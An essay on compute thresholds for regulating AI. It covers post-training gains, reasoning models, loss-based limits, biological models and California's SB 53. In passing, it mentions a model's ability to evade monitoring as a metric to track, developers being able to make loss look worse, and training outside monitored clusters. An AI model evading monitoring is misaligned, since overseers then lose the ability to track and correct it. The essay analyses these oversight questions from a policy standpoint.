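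Post-training can also improve a model out of proportion to the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. The largest share they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They recommended measuring only pretraining compute and setting thresholds with a safety margin of about a factor of ten. They didn't expect post-training to let a model skip several generations of scaling, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models.

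Reasoning models, which rely on reinforcement learning, have since cast doubt on that expectation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, presents new evidence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not pass a limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

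Loss is one step further along Heim and Koessler's chain than compute. Better data and better pretraining methods lower the loss, so it reflects improvements that a count of operations misses. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal measure of general capability:

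| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

The reasoning model scores higher in both pairs. A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The scores seem to be on about the same scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and on which o1 scores 142.67. Epoch AI found that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 6 points a year, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals about two and a half years of progress.

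If o1 was built on a base similar to GPT-4o's, a compute total that includes reinforcement learning would at least show that o1 had more training, but not how much the extra training improved it. All four models are almost certainly far above 10^23 FLOP, so a label at that threshold doesn't distinguish them.

Kaplan has two further objections to limits on loss, according to 凤凰网科技. A developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Such limits might also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing unintended behaviour. The first objection applies less to compute limits because a developer can't easily get the same model with fewer operations. But a compute limit that covered only pretraining could also push companies towards reinforcement learning.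 Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A model's training total doesn't include computation used after release. A 7-billion-parameter model uses about 7 × 10^12 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it first works through the problem in 20,000 tokens, it uses about 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP, or 40 times as much. If it makes 64 such attempts and a program picks the best, the total is about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same in all three cases. Developers usually have to train a model to use long reasoning well, and that training counts toward the total, though it may add little.

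### Risk in narrow and biological models

How much risk a model's capabilities pose depends on many factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people are both willing and able to cause harm, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. Any of these can change after a model's release, so it may become more or less dangerous even though its training compute stays the same.

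Crossing the threshold doesn't show that a model has broad uses. AlphaGo Zero was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but it can only play Go. The EU excludes most such models through its output test and its exception for narrow models. Epoch AI's dataset includes them, but it lists what each model is for, so readers can filter them out.

Specialised biological models are a harder case, because a small one could be dangerous. Heim and Koessler distinguish tools built for one task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, from language-style models trained on many biological sequences. Task-specific tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their capability depends much more on the quality of their data. Researchers have also published far less on how such tools improve with scale. Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold could make sense for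 the language-style models but were unsure, because the evidence on them was also thin.

If the hundredfold difference is a fair guide, 10^23 FLOP for a biological tool corresponds to about 10^25 for a general-purpose model. By that measure, Biden's order was stricter about biology than the difference in scale alone would justify. A lower threshold also covers more developers, and Heim and Koessler warn that it may become unworkable if too many of them can reach it.

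Compute also can't show what a developer left out of the training data. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the data for Evo 2, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. A smaller model trained mainly on those viruses might well be more dangerous but could fall below the old US threshold. To identify such a model, a regulator would have to ask what data the developer used.

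### Scientific influence and use

Some of the most influential models used very little compute by current standards. The first transformer took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a fourteen-thousandth of the threshold, and most leading language models still use its basic design. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

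Roughly six in seven of the models Epoch AI listed as notable in mid-2026 were not marked as large-scale, assuming the overlap between its notable and large-scale files was about the same as in March.

The figures show that a history of AI based on the large-scale list would leave out most of the field's important work. But many of the models it would omit are decades old, and their developers could not have used 10^23 FLOP, so the figures don't show that small models released today are as likely to be influential as large ones. Notability also depends partly on compute, since an expensive training run is enough to qualify a model as notable.

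Training compute can also be a poor guide to how widely a model is used, most obviously when a developer trains a large model and doesn't release it. Regulators can measure use directly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler cite this rule and suggest combining compute with user numbers to identify the most widely used AI models, though nobody can count users before a release.

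For small models, heavy training may be a better sign of expected use than of capability. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on 60,000 tokens for every parameter. With the same compute, it could have trained a larger, better model on less text. But a larger model needs more compute each time it runs, and a 600-million-parameter model can run on a phone. A developer that expects heavy use has good reason to keep a model small and use extra compute to train it. That is probably why Qwen3-0.6B exists and why it is above the threshold.

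### Frontier models below 10^26

High thresholds, by contrast, can miss models that clearly matter. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability.

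According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a narrow counting rule doesn't explain it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, noted that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's loss chart ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the last scores well above Fable 5.2.

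The disclosure matters in California because SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone. As the National Law Review explains, the law covers a developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic is probably still covered. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, and a leading model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not qualify. The law would not cover a rival that reached the same capability without ever exceeding the threshold.

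Legislators excluded foundation models below the compute threshold to answer the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Another such change removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

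McCandlish's statement cites a California review, probably the report that the state's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. If the standards did apply to every company, the state would not need a compute threshold to determine who is covered, but it would still need a way to decide which models deserve the most attention.

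Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This would match the EU's figure for systemic risk and cover the model at 5 × 10^25. Limiting it to large developers would exempt small companies that can afford the roughly $20 million in chip rental but not a large compliance department, but it would also exempt any small company with a very capable model. Cutting the threshold tenfold would not be a lasting fix, because it makes up for only a little over two years of progress if the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months.

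The disclosure also weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that regulators will have time to adjust. Their argument works best when outsiders can see progress as it happens, but Anthropic's efficiency gains were largely private until the company described them. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he halved his guess of the hardware used and reconsidered the number format and the model's size. In the same discussion, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since someone might train a dangerous model outside those clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

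None of this uncertainty affects the 10^23 label. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP used 500 times the threshold, so its classification would be the same even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 100. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, developers would need about six years to match that model's capability with 10^23 FLOP. Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time gives about four to ten and a half years. It could take less time if AI speeds up the research.

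A threshold this low errs mainly by including too many models. In March 2026, about one in three models in Epoch AI's large-scale file were notable models, and one in thirteen were frontier models. McCandlish's statement concerns models hundreds of times larger, so it is no reason to think that a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP is important, or that one trained with 7 × 10^22, such as Phi-3-mini, is not.

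The excess is likely to grow as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the chip time for 10^23 FLOP would cost about $20,000 in seven years, which is what 10^22 FLOP costs today. The EU's threshold would then cover the kind of student project that the Commission excluded when it abandoned its draft figure.
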